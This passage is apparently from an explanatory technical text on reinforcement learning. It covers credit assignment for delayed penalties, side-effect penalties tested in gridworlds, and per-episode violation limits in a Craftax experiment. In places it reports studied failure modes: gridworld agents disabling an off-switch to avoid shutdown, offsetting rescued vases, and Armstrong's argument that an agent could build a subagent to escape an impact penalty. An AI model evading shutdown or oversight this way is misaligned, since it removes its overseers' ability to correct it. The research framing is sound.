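The extra setting λ ranges from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 the estimate uses the rewards that actually followed, as in Monte Carlo learning, and at λ = 0 it uses only the immediate error.

Suppose γ is 0.99, λ is 0.8 and the pump seizes 20 days after the eighth skim. Under the discounted objective, the penalty of 100 is worth about 82 at the time of the skim. Its direct weight in the advantage estimate is (γλ)²⁰ = 0.792²⁰, or about 0.009, so it contributes only −0.94. If the *critic*, the network that learns the value function, still estimates 0 everywhere, the skim's estimated advantage is 1 − 0.94, or +0.06. Training then makes the skim slightly more likely, although it is a very bad action under the discounted objective.

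The critic has to supply the missing weight. Once it has learned that an empty tank leads to a seized pump, its value estimate drops as soon as the agent takes the eighth unit. If the agent would normally have left that unit alone, the error that day is 1 − 81.8 = −80.8. When the pump later seizes, the error is 0 because the value estimate already includes the loss. Schulman and colleagues describe this as potential-based shaping with the value function as the potential, which turns a delayed effect into an immediate one. A perfect critic makes the effect completely immediate, and they hope that a good approximation does so partially.

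A λ of 0.8 is fairly low compared with the values between 0.96 and 0.99 that worked best for the two-legged robots. At 0.96, the direct weight after 20 steps is about 0.36. Schulman and colleagues found λ = 0 too biased to work well. They also point out that a λ below 1 introduces bias only when the critic is inaccurate, whereas a γ below 1 introduces bias even when the critic is accurate. The critic is likely to be least accurate for rare harm, because it has seen few examples. It also cannot predict a seized pump from a state that contains no information about the water level.

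### One penalty for every action

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in language-model training, developers commonly set γ to 1 because episodes are finite, and the reward typically arrives only at the end. It also reports that most methods use Monte Carlo credit assignment and few use learned value estimates. Late harm within the episode therefore keeps its full weight, but the training signal gives little help in locating its cause.

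The clearest case is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts the same task several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage of every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in that attempt. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes the same uniform rule for agents that act over many turns. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, Zhang (2026) points out that if an agent makes one mistaken tool call early on, training penalizes the many sound actions that follow just as heavily. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents took about 64 turns per task.

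Dividing by the standard deviation also limits what a large penalty can achieve. Suppose that, in eight attempts at the ten-day tank, seven stop at seven skims and one skims all ten. If the monitor misses the violation, the rewards are seven 7s and a 10, and the harmful attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6. If the monitor catches it and the penalty is 4, the harmful attempt scores 6 and its advantage is about −2.6. With a penalty of 4,000, its advantage is still about −2.6, because the standard deviation has grown in proportion. In groups like this, training discourages the violation only if the monitor catches more than half of cases, and a larger penalty cannot make up for a lower detection rate.

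Zhang writes the rule without the division. In that version, the average push on the harmful attempt is proportional to 3 − qF, so the earlier condition for deterrence, qF > 3, applies again. A designer who relies on rare but severe penalties therefore needs to know which version the training software uses. In both versions, the advantages are all zero if all eight attempts receive the same reward, so training does not correct a violation that every attempt commits and every inspection catches.

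Training with uniform credit can still identify the harmful action over many episodes. Harmless actions appear in both penalized and unpenalized attempts, so the updates to them tend to cancel, while the harmful action appears mostly in penalized attempts. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that some of this happens within a single group of attempts. If several attempts begin with identical text, the combined update to that text is the same as if the algorithm had scored it by their average reward. For example, if four attempts open with the same tool call and one ends in a penalty, the penalty makes the opening slightly less likely, and the rest of its effect falls on the text after the attempts diverge.

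The proof assumes a common variant of GRPO and one update per batch. In Sullivan and Koller's tests on mathematics problems, attempts often shared openings. Agents' attempts at long tasks probably share less, because each soon leads to different text. Sullivan and Koller also give an example of a flaw in which the opening of a successful attempt gets a negative advantage because other attempts with the same opening failed. A penalty could similarly teach an agent to avoid a sensible first step, such as reading the tank's gauge, if harmful attempts often start with it.

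*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with a reward for each reasoning step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards from its step onward. A penalty at step 40 then lowers the advantage of steps 1 to 40, but not of later steps. This can penalize an earlier step that set up the harm, but it penalizes every other earlier step equally.

### Moving the penalty back to its cause

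*RUDDER* uses a second network to predict the episode's total return after every step, based on the episode so far. The change in the prediction becomes the reward for that step. If the prediction for the tank falls by 100 at the eighth skim and stays there until the pump seizes, that skim receives the whole penalty. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this redistribution leaves the best policies unchanged, because each episode's total reward stays the same. Redistribution can therefore speed up learning from a penalty, but it cannot make up for one that is too small or missing.

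The researchers tested the method in small simulated worlds with γ set to 1, so credit assignment was the only obstacle. In one, a bomb explodes at the end of the episode, and the agent has to walk towards it to defuse it. Each step towards the bomb brings a small penalty and each step away a small reward. Over 100 trials at each delay, the method learned significantly faster than the temporal-difference and Monte Carlo methods, and its advantage grew with the delay. The gain was smaller on 52 Atari games, where its final score was higher than the standard algorithm's on 29 and lower on 23. The prediction network works poorly on very long sequences and can create spurious rewards. It can also fail to identify the cause if later states already show the damage, so the researchers had it use the changes between steps.

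*Hindsight credit* starts from the outcome. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) credits a past decision according to how likely it is to have led to what the agent then observed. In the version that conditions on the return, which Pignatelli and colleagues set out, the credit is

1 − π/h

where π is the probability that the policy takes the action and h is the probability that it took the action, given the return. Suppose the agent takes the eighth skim in 20 percent of episodes and the pump seizes in exactly those episodes. Given a seized pump, h is 1, so the skim's credit is 0.8. If the agent reads the gauge half the time whatever happens, the credit for that is 1 − 0.5/0.5, or 0. As *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, the method does not update actions that have no effect on the outcome. Its difficulty is learning h from limited data,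 which is hardest for rare accidents.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, adapted the idea to language models. They insert the successful outcome into the model's prompt and compute the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. Actions with a higher probability than the average for the attempt get extra credit. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, success on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, rose from 77.6 percent under GRPO to 91.4 percent. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it rose from 66.1 to 73.8 percent. An earlier method, GiGPO, had reached 90.8 and 72.8 percent, so most of the gain seems to come from assigning credit to individual steps, which both methods do.

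This method finds the causes of success, and its designers remove any negative hindsight signal from successful attempts. A harmful step that helps to complete the task would therefore gain credit. Better credit assignment reinforces harm whenever harmful behaviour earns more reward. For example, an algorithm that identifies the overfilled bucket as the reason for the mopping reward will teach the robot to spill water sooner.

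### Scoring single steps

Other recent methods vary how much weight training gives to step-level credit. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces that weight where later actions and chance explain most of the variation in returns. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes episode-level and step-level credit according to how improbable the model's response was. Both papers report better results than their comparison methods on household and shopping tasks. However, improbability may be a poor guide to harm, since every action in a harmful chain can be routine.

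Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, ask a separate model whether each step made progress towards the task. They standardize the answers and add them to the advantage. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the success rate from GRPO's 66.3 percent to 90.0 percent on ALFWorld, and from 59.1 to 72.2 percent on WebShop. The method also provides a signal when every attempt in a group fails, as happened in 14 of the first 16 groups on WebShop.

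In the shopping task, the untrained agent mostly bought the wrong products, so buying scored below searching. Comparing every step with the group's average would have taught the agent to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues avoided this by comparing purchases only with other purchases. A moral judge that scores steps could similarly teach an agent to give up a whole type of action that it performs badly at first. Fan and colleagues also state that their step credit has a discount of zero and is not potential-based, so it can change the policy that training produces. A safety designer may want that change, but the agent can also learn to game the step scores.

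None of these language-model experiments traced a penalty for harm. Success on a household task is frequent and clearly defined, but damage may be neither. Zhang shows how badly logs alone can mislead, using the example of an agent that chooses between two tools according to a condition missing from the log, and always succeeds. In one world, the first tool always works and the second works only under the conditions in which the agent picks it. In another, the reverse is true. The logs are identical in both worlds, so no calculation on them can show which tool is better. A developer can find out by restoring the environment to the moment before the choice and trying both tools, which is feasible in a simulator but often impossible with a live website or a real pump.

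### Penalizing the cause or the harm

A designer can attach the penalty to the harm when it occurs or to the action that will cause it. Penalizing the harm requires no foresight from the judge, who only has to notice the result, such as a seized pump. This approach covers harms that arise through chains of events nobody anticipated, but it works only if the agent's horizon is long enough to include the harm and training can trace the harm to its cause. The agent also has to cause the harm during training, probably many times, before it learns to avoid it.

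Penalizing the action itself removes the delay between the action and its penalty. At γ = 0.99, a penalty just above 1 on the eighth skim deters the agent as well as a penalty of 152 when the pump seizes 500 days later. Penalizing the action also works when the harm will appear only after the episode has ended. But the judge has to forecast the harm, and each wrong forecast either punishes a harmless action or leaves a harmful one unpunished.

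Even a judge who compares an action with doing nothing can miss a delayed effect. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), which proposes a penalty for side effects, gives the example of an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The penalty depends on how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, one of which gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. Right after the first step, the attainable return for that goal is 1/(1 − γ) if the agent disabled the switch and γ/(1 − γ) if it waited, because it could still disable the switch on the next step. A judge who compares the choices at that point finds a difference of only 1. If the judge instead uses a model of the environment to simulate both choices up to the shutdown, the difference is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99.

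## Gridworld experiments with penalties for side effects

The off-switch example comes from research on *side effects*, disruptions that an agent's task doesn't require. A designer who wants a robot to carry a box across a room could penalize it for breaking a vase or scratching the floor, but couldn't list every possible side effect. The alternative is to penalize the agent at every step for any change it makes to its surroundings.

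Some changes are necessary, however. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a DeepMind paper, give the example of an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, so a ban on irreversible changes would rule out omelettes. They therefore use a penalty that a large enough task reward can outweigh:

reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

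The *baseline* is the state used for comparison, the *deviation measure* d measures the distance from it, and β is the weight of the penalty. Unlike potential-based shaping, the penalty is meant to change the best policy. Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure in *gridworlds*, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time.

### Three baselines

The obvious baseline is the *starting state*, but it also penalises the agent for changes that would happen without it. In the Sushi level, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent only has to reach a goal square. Once the customer eats the dish, the starting state can no longer be reached. An agent with this baseline can therefore lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

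The second baseline is *inaction from the start*, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing for the whole episode. The customer eats in that state too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. This baseline has a different fault in the Vase level, where a vase is about to fall off a belt and the agent earns 50 for removing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which is called *offsetting*.

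*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, which compares the current state with the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent receives one penalty for rescuing the vase, at the same moment as the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back.

### Three measures of deviation

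*Unreachability* measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. If the shortest route from state x to state y takes N steps, the reachability R(x; y) is γᴺ, or 0 if no route exists, and the penalty is 1 − R(current; baseline). The penalty reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without increasing it.

*Relative reachability* counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

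d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| states s. Suppose a level has 100 states, all reachable from the baseline. Pushing a box into a corner makes 40 of them unreachable, and pushing it into the open makes 5 unreachable. Without discounting, the penalties are 0.4 and 0.05, whereas unreachability could be 1 in both cases.

*Attainable utility* replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. It averages the absolute change in the best return the agent could get under each one. The full method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives an agent that takes action a in state s the reward

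R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent can still get under auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random, reasoning that breaking things reduces the agent's ability to pursue almost any goal, including the correct one that the designer failed to write down.

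### Results on the small levels

Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learner for 10,000 episodes on each level and scored it on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted, with 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the unsafe one. Besides Sushi and Vase, they used a Box level, where the shortest path pushes a box into a corner where it can't be retrieved, and a level with an off-switch that the agent can disable.

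| Level | Bad behaviour | Combinations that fail | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Interference | Relative reachability or attainable utility with the starting state | Every measure with either inaction baseline; unreachability with the starting state |
| Vase | Offsetting | Most measures with inaction from the start | Every measure with the starting state or stepwise inaction |
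| Box | Ignoring the size of an effect | Unreachability with every baseline | Relative reachability and attainable utility with every baseline |
| Off-switch | Avoiding shutdown | Inaction from the start, if only losses count | Inaction from the start, if gains count too; every measure with the starting state |

Unreachability passes the Sushi level with the starting state baseline only because its penalty is always at the maximum there, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. Relative reachability and attainable utility both pass the first three levels with the stepwise inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues did not test that baseline on the off-switch level because their method of simulating inaction did not work there.

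An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on Sushi and 0.98 on Vase, so those levels mainly measure problems that the penalty itself causes. Box is the only one of the first three levels where a penalty prevents harm that would otherwise happen every time. The conditions were also generous, because the researchers chose β using the hidden score, which a designer would not normally have, and gave the agent a perfect model of what inaction would lead to. A combination that fails under these conditions is probably faulty, but passing is much weaker evidence that a combination would work elsewhere.

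Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five levels. Their full method, which planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model, passed them all. A version that learned without a model and compared outcomes after a single step failed the off-switch level, because it disabled the switch unless λ was above 1. But with λ above 1, the agent never finishes a task that ends at a goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty is exactly λ and the net reward, 1 − λ, is negative.

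An agent penalized only for losses of ability also disabled its off switch, because avoiding shutdown left it able to do more. Penalizing gains in ability as well fixes this, but Krakovna and colleagues note that it can also discourage desirable changes.

### A larger world

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread long after the agent has left. The agent earned reward for building grey cells or removing red ones. The researchers separately scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of each episode with the pattern that would have developed without the agent. The agent did not see this score, which covered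 the whole episode and so could reveal harm that had built up gradually.

The penalty used one auxiliary goal, the output of a small network that compressed the agent's view into a single number. The comparison agent used the same training algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build cells, few fragile patterns | 27.8% | higher |
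| Remove cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Build cells, more fragile patterns | 63% | lower |
| Build cells while new ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |

An agent with a cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from the starting state, avoided side effects better than one using attainable utility preservation in the second and third tasks, but it earned less reward. In the fourth task, where cells kept changing by themselves, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

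These results are encouraging because a single auxiliary goal protected many of the green cells without being tailored to them. But the protection was partial, and the main comparison tested agents on the boards they had trained on. When every episode used a new board, side effects tended to increase, though they stayed below those of the unpenalized agent. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary goals gave poor results, although adding goals had helped in the small gridworlds. Turner and colleagues could not explain why.

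### Small changes that add up

None of the small levels tests accumulation directly, but the ten-day water tank shows what to expect. If the state is the number of units taken, from 0 to 10, and we ignore the time limit, each skim makes exactly one state unreachable because water never returns. With stepwise inaction and no discounting, the relative reachability penalty is 1/11 for every skim, including the eighth. This is another flat penalty, so it cannot make the agent stop at seven.

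The stepwise baseline is recalculated from the agent's previous state at each step, so water already missing counts as normal. The baseline of inaction from the start still compares the tank with a full one, but it penalizes the agent every day for the same missing unit, so taking a unit early brings a larger total penalty than taking it late.

Attainable utility can do better if one auxiliary goal gives a reward for each day the pump runs. The first seven skims do not change the best return under that goal, and the eighth reduces it to zero, so the penalty applies only to the eighth. The designer has to know that the pump matters, but not which skim will wreck it. However, the agent's value estimates have to reflect which skim will do so, and randomly drawn goals would single out the eighth only by luck.

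### Delayed effects

A one-step comparison can also miss delayed harm, as with the off-switch. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing online as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase hits the ground, doing nothing would also end with a broken vase, so the agent gets no penalty for breaking it.

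The usual response is an *inaction rollout*, which simulates doing nothing for many steps, once from the state after the agent's action and once from the baseline. The vase breaks only in the first simulation, so the agent gets the penalty when it lets go of it.

The rollouts in the 2019 gridworlds compared the two futures at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step instead, using the weighted value

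(1 − γ) × [V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …]

where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states in one simulation. Discounting weakens this penalty for distant losses, just as it weakens a late penalty on the harm itself.

Rollouts can also penalize the wrong step. In another of Vika's examples, an agent accelerates a car towards its destination while a pedestrian is crossing at a red light further along the road. The car would hit the pedestrian if the agent did nothing more, so the agent is penalized for accelerating, whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, a collision is the default outcome, so running the light brings no further penalty, while braking probably does. After this set-up step, the agent only has to carry on to cause harm, and the penalty gives it no reason to stop.

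Vika proposes returning to inaction from the start as the baseline, which would favour braking, and using the task reward to prevent offsetting. In the Vase level, the agent would earn reward at every step while the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue. The designer would have to describe the finished task correctly, which is easier than listing harms, but could still get it wrong.

Doing nothing may be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving. They suggest following the road as a better default, but defining such a default for every task is hard.

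### Getting a second agent to do the work

*Subagents and impact measures*, a series of online posts by Armstrong, describes a more deliberate way to avoid the penalty. The agent builds a second agent that pursues the same task reward, and the first agent then does nothing for the rest of the episode. With a stepwise inaction baseline and no rollouts, the first agent's penalty from then on is zero, because its behaviour matches the baseline. The second agent can take any action, provided the first remains able to do nothing.

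In the discussion of the post *Stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*, Vika replied that if the designer chose suitable auxiliary goals, rollouts would show the second agent's future effects, and the first agent would be penalized for creating it. Armstrong answered that this penalty must also be larger than the penalty for the alternatives, and that creating a second agent might be penalized less than any safe way of doing the task. *(In)action rollouts* adds that the rollouts simulate only futures in which the first agent does nothing. Once the second agent sees the first agent act, it knows it is not in one of those futures and is almost unrestricted.

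These arguments concern what the incentives allow, and no agent in the gridworlds could build a helper. Researchers still use stepwise inaction, for example in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025).

Turner raised a more basic limit in the comments on Vika's post. The penalty tracks what the agent itself could still achieve, so a vase broken on the other side of the planet would not affect it. Turner also accepted that a complete solution would need some knowledge of what people value, since lost options alone cannot determine how many pigeons are worth one cat. The small levels don't raise this question, because every object on the board affects what the agent can do. They also don't reward a hack that takes several steps, unlike the camera-blocking gridworld of Farquhar and colleagues.

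### Impact penalties for language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents the closest recent descendant of attainable utility preservation. Overman and Bayati point out that the original method needs optimal value functions for every auxiliary goal and has no principled way to set λ. They replace the value functions with scores from weaker language models. The penalty is the total difference between the scores for a proposed action and those for a safe default, and λ rises after a violation and falls after a step without one. The system uses the penalty to choose among actions but does not train on it, so this is policy shaping.

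Overman and Bayati tested the penalty on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-adventure games with moral choices, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the player and five Claude Haiku 4.5 overseers. Over 100 steps of one game, the violation rate was 21.5 percent without the penalty and 10.9 percent with a target of 10 percent, while the average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. With a target of 5 percent, the violation rate was 6.2 percent and the average reward was 39.5, not far above the 35.0 for always taking the safest option. A model counted violations one step at a time, so these figures would not include harm that only a whole sequence of steps causes. Overman and Bayati add that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

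*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) addresses the risk that a large task reward outweighs the penalty. It ranks five objectives, placing low impact above the task, and weights them so that no task reward can compensate for a violation. The paper proves guarantees under stated assumptions but includes no experiment with a language model.

Other researchers penalize specific acts during training. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on command-line tasks with a penalty for each destructive command. Violations averaged 0.66 per episode, compared with 3.71 when training rewarded only the outcome, and the model issued about three times as many productive commands. It solved only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so the test is little evidence of how the penalty affects performance. The count covered only the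 kind of violation the penalty targeted, so it would miss damage from a sequence of permitted commands. In a separate test, a penalty with no outcome reward reduced task success to zero in every run, much as a high λ left the SafeLife agent inactive.

Another approach is to label tools by what they do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) classes sending an email as destructive, because nobody can take it back once it has been read, and requires the user's confirmation first. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models on correct examples, and adding examples of mistakes did not help further. The habit of asking first carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools.

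*POLAR* (2026) scores each tool call by how far later calls could undo or compensate for it, then adds up the loss over the whole sequence. The total can therefore reflect damage that builds up through many small losses, which the stepwise baseline treats as normal.

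## A survival-game experiment comparing four ways to penalize violations

A penalty that resets at every step cannot enforce a limit on an agent's total violations. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) compared per-step penalties with one that depends on the whole episode. They trained agents to play a survival game and counted the violations in each episode, instead of reporting only an average.

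### The game and its three dilemmas

The experiment uses Craftax, a game that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built as a fast test for learning algorithms. It resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, finds food and fights creatures on nine randomly generated floors. Each of the 65 achievements is worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points the first time the player completes it in an episode, and each point of health lost or regained changes the score by 0.1. A training run lasts a billion steps, which would take a person more than six years of continuous play.

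Singh and colleagues defined three dilemmas. In No Killing, killing a cow, a bat or a snail is a violation. These creatures are easy food, but the agent can do well by growing plants instead. Sustainability allows eight units of wood per episode, and every further unit is a violation. In Proportional Force, killing a hostile creature that was more than five tiles away is a violation. A program checks the game state after each step, and each violation carries a fixed penalty of −10.

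Violations of the wood budget accumulate over many steps, like the skims from the water tank, so the detector has to count the units of wood the agent takes. Singh and colleagues set the budget at eight units because an unpenalized agent usually takes more. The ninth unit does no particular damage in the game.

### Fixed penalties and fixed weights

The first method adds the −10 to the game's reward and trains on the sum, under one of three enforcement rules. The "absolute" rule ends the episode at the first violation, and the "calculated" rule ends it at the fourth. The "heuristic" rule only applies the penalty. Ending an episode is a further penalty because the agent loses any reward it could still have earned.

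The second method multiplies the −10 penalty by a weight of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, trains a separate agent for each weight, and never ends an episode early. If the game reward has a weight of 1, the lowest penalty weight deducts 1 point per violation. Singh and colleagues estimate that a violation in No Killing is worth about 2.5 points to the agent, so killing still increases its total reward at that weight.

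### A constraint on the average

The third method lets the designer state a limit and leaves training to find the penalty. It treats the task as a *constrained Markov decision process*, which means maximizing one total while keeping another below a limit. With R for an episode's game reward, C for its number of violations and d for the budget, the problem is

maximize average R, subject to average C ≤ d

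The usual way to solve it is to replace the constraint with a penalty of λ per violation, where λ is a *Lagrange multiplier* that changes during training. After each policy update, the algorithm measures the recent average number of violations, Ĉ, and sets

λ ← λ + η(Ĉ − d)

while keeping λ between 0 and a fixed maximum. The constant η sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose d is 0.5, η is 1 and λ is 2. If the agent averages 0.9 violations per episode, λ rises to 2.4. If it averages 0.1, λ falls to 1.6. Singh and colleagues trained agents with budgets of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4.

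*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows why an adjustable penalty can solve a problem that no fixed penalty can. In its example, an agent moves between a hub and two rooms, and has to leave the hub after every visit. It must spend at least a third of its time in each room and as much of the rest as possible in the hub. Choosing between the available moves by coin toss solves the problem exactly.

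Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step in the hub and a fixed reward for each step in a room. No choice of room rewards makes the right policy the only optimal one. If both room rewards are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the hub, which leaves too little time for the rooms. If one room's reward is above 1 and higher than the other room's, the agent never leaves that room. If both room rewards are 1, every policy is equally good.

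With multipliers, the reward for a neglected room rises until the agent moves there, then falls until it leaves. The time spent in each room meets the requirement on average, although no single policy along the way has to. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore warn against stopping such an algorithm and assuming that its current policy is close to the best one. They keep updating the multipliers after training and include them in what the agent observes.

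### How clean episodes pay for bad ones

Fixed weights and Lagrange multipliers share a limitation, because both produce a linear penalty. For any given λ,

average of (R − λC) = average R − λ × average C

Under a linear penalty, an agent's average score depends only on its average game reward and its average number of violations. Suppose one agent kills one creature in half of its episodes, and another kills ten creatures in one episode out of twenty and none in the rest. Both average 0.5 violations per episode, so if their average game reward is equal, they score the same.

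Standard algorithms do produce such patterns. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five of them on simulated robots that had to navigate around hazards, with a budget of 25 violations per episode. On one task, the CPO algorithm averaged 19 violations, within the budget, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. *SteinGate* (2026) and *BCPPO* (2026) both propose new training methods motivated by the same weakness.

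The alternative is to score each episode first and average afterwards. Let G stand for an episode's pair of totals, game reward and violations, and let u be a rule that turns the pair into one score. The designer can maximize either of two quantities:

u(average of G), or the average of u(G)

The first is the *scalarized expected returns* criterion and the second is *expected scalarized returns*. They agree whenever u is linear. Suppose instead that u gives an episode its full game reward if it has at most one violation, and nothing otherwise. Under the first criterion, both agents keep their full reward because each averages 0.5 violations per episode. Under the second, the agent with the massacre loses the reward from one episode in twenty, while the other agent loses nothing.

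The right criterion depends on how the harm works. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, use the example of toxic exposure, where one small dose may be harmless but many in a month are harmful. They simulated three workers sharing three tasks over 30 days.

- Scoring each day separately kept workers on the tasks that suited their skills, with no limit on anyone's total.
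- Scoring each worker's monthly total led to a rota that kept all three near the monthly threshold, although some daily doses exceeded the daily limit.
- Scoring the long-run average protected the two more experienced workers at the expense of the third.

The example is deliberately simple, but it shows that a rule about episode totals can allow a dangerous single step, and a rule about steps can allow a dangerous total. Combining all three criteria did not solve the problem, because it exposed the least experienced worker even more.

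### Turning an episode's score into rewards for each step

The fourth method in the Craftax study maximizes the average of u(G). For a budget of k violations, its rule is

u = gate × R − C, where gate = 1/(1 + e^(−12(k + 0.5 − C)))

With k = 1, the gate is 0.998 after one violation and 0.002 after two, so the agent keeps almost all its game reward within the budget and almost none beyond it. Each violation also subtracts 1 point, which is less than a kill is worth in No Killing, so the agent has some reason to use its budget. A stricter version sets the budget to zero and subtracts 10 points per violation.

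This rule scores a finished episode, whereas ordinary training algorithms expect a reward at every step. Singh and colleagues therefore keep running totals and reward each step by the change in u:

reward for a step = u(totals after the step) − u(totals before it)

The table follows an invented episode with k = 1, treating the gate as exactly 1 or 0 and ignoring any game reward from the kills.

| What happens | Game reward so far | Kills so far | u | Reward received |
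|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent completes achievements worth 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | +20 |
| It kills a cow | 20 | 1 | 19 | −1 |
| It completes achievements worth 10 | 30 | 1 | 29 | +10 |
| It kills another cow | 30 | 2 | −2 | −31 |
| It completes achievements worth 4 | 34 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The rewards add up to −2, the score of the whole episode, because the intermediate values cancel in a telescoping sum, as in potential-based shaping. But here nothing returns the total to zero at the end, so the agent never gets the 31 points back, and the best policy changes.

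The second kill brings a much larger penalty than the first, though the act is the same. The agent can learn this only if it can tell the two situations apart, so Singh and colleagues add the running totals to its observations. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) likewise argues that an exact record of past costs helps assign credit for violations during training. In Sustainability, the added total covers only violations, so the agent has to use its network's memory to keep track of the eight permitted units.

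Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, independently use running totals and telescoping rewards for tasks that never end. Their penalty for a further violation grows with the accumulated total, up to a fixed maximum. They prove that the total violation and reward shortfall over T steps both grow roughly with √T, so the per-step averages shrink towards zero. However, good behaviour builds up a surplus that can offset later violations. The same technique can therefore enforce either an average or a per-episode limit, depending on how the designer defines the total.

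The cancellation is exact only at γ = 1. With a lower discount factor, the amount added at one step and the amount subtracted at the next have different weights, so part of every intermediate value remains. Training used γ = 0.99, and the test episodes lasted roughly 300 steps. A reward 300 steps away counts for about 5 percent of its full value, so early in an episode the agent gives little weight to much of the game reward that a second kill would forfeit.

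### Design and results

Singh and colleagues trained 183 agents, all with the same network and training algorithm. Each setting had three runs that differed only in their random seed, and each run lasted a billion steps. They tested every agent in a version of the game with the detector running but no penalties or early endings. They counted every kill because Craftax's achievement records register only the first kill of each creature type in an episode, which would hide repeated violations.

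Without a penalty, the agents averaged 37.1 points, killed a harmless creature in 95 percent of No Killing episodes, and took about five units too much wood in Sustainability. The strictest setting of each method almost eliminated violations and reduced the score to about 31. With the plain −10 penalty and no early ending, only about 1 percent of No Killing episodes included a kill. An ordinary per-step penalty is therefore enough here when the designer wants no violations, the detector recognises each one, and the penalty exceeds what the agent gains from the violation.

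When the designer tolerates some violations, the methods produce the same trade-off between average return and average violations. Singh and colleagues expected this, because a suitable linear weighting can reach any point on that trade-off. They argue that if a new method had appeared to do better on these averages, the other methods would probably have been poorly tuned.

Differences appear in the spread of violations across episodes. The table compares No Killing agents with similar returns, each tested on about 2,400 episodes.

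| Method | Average return | Kills per 1,000 steps | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode rule, budget of 1 | 34.2 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Linear weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

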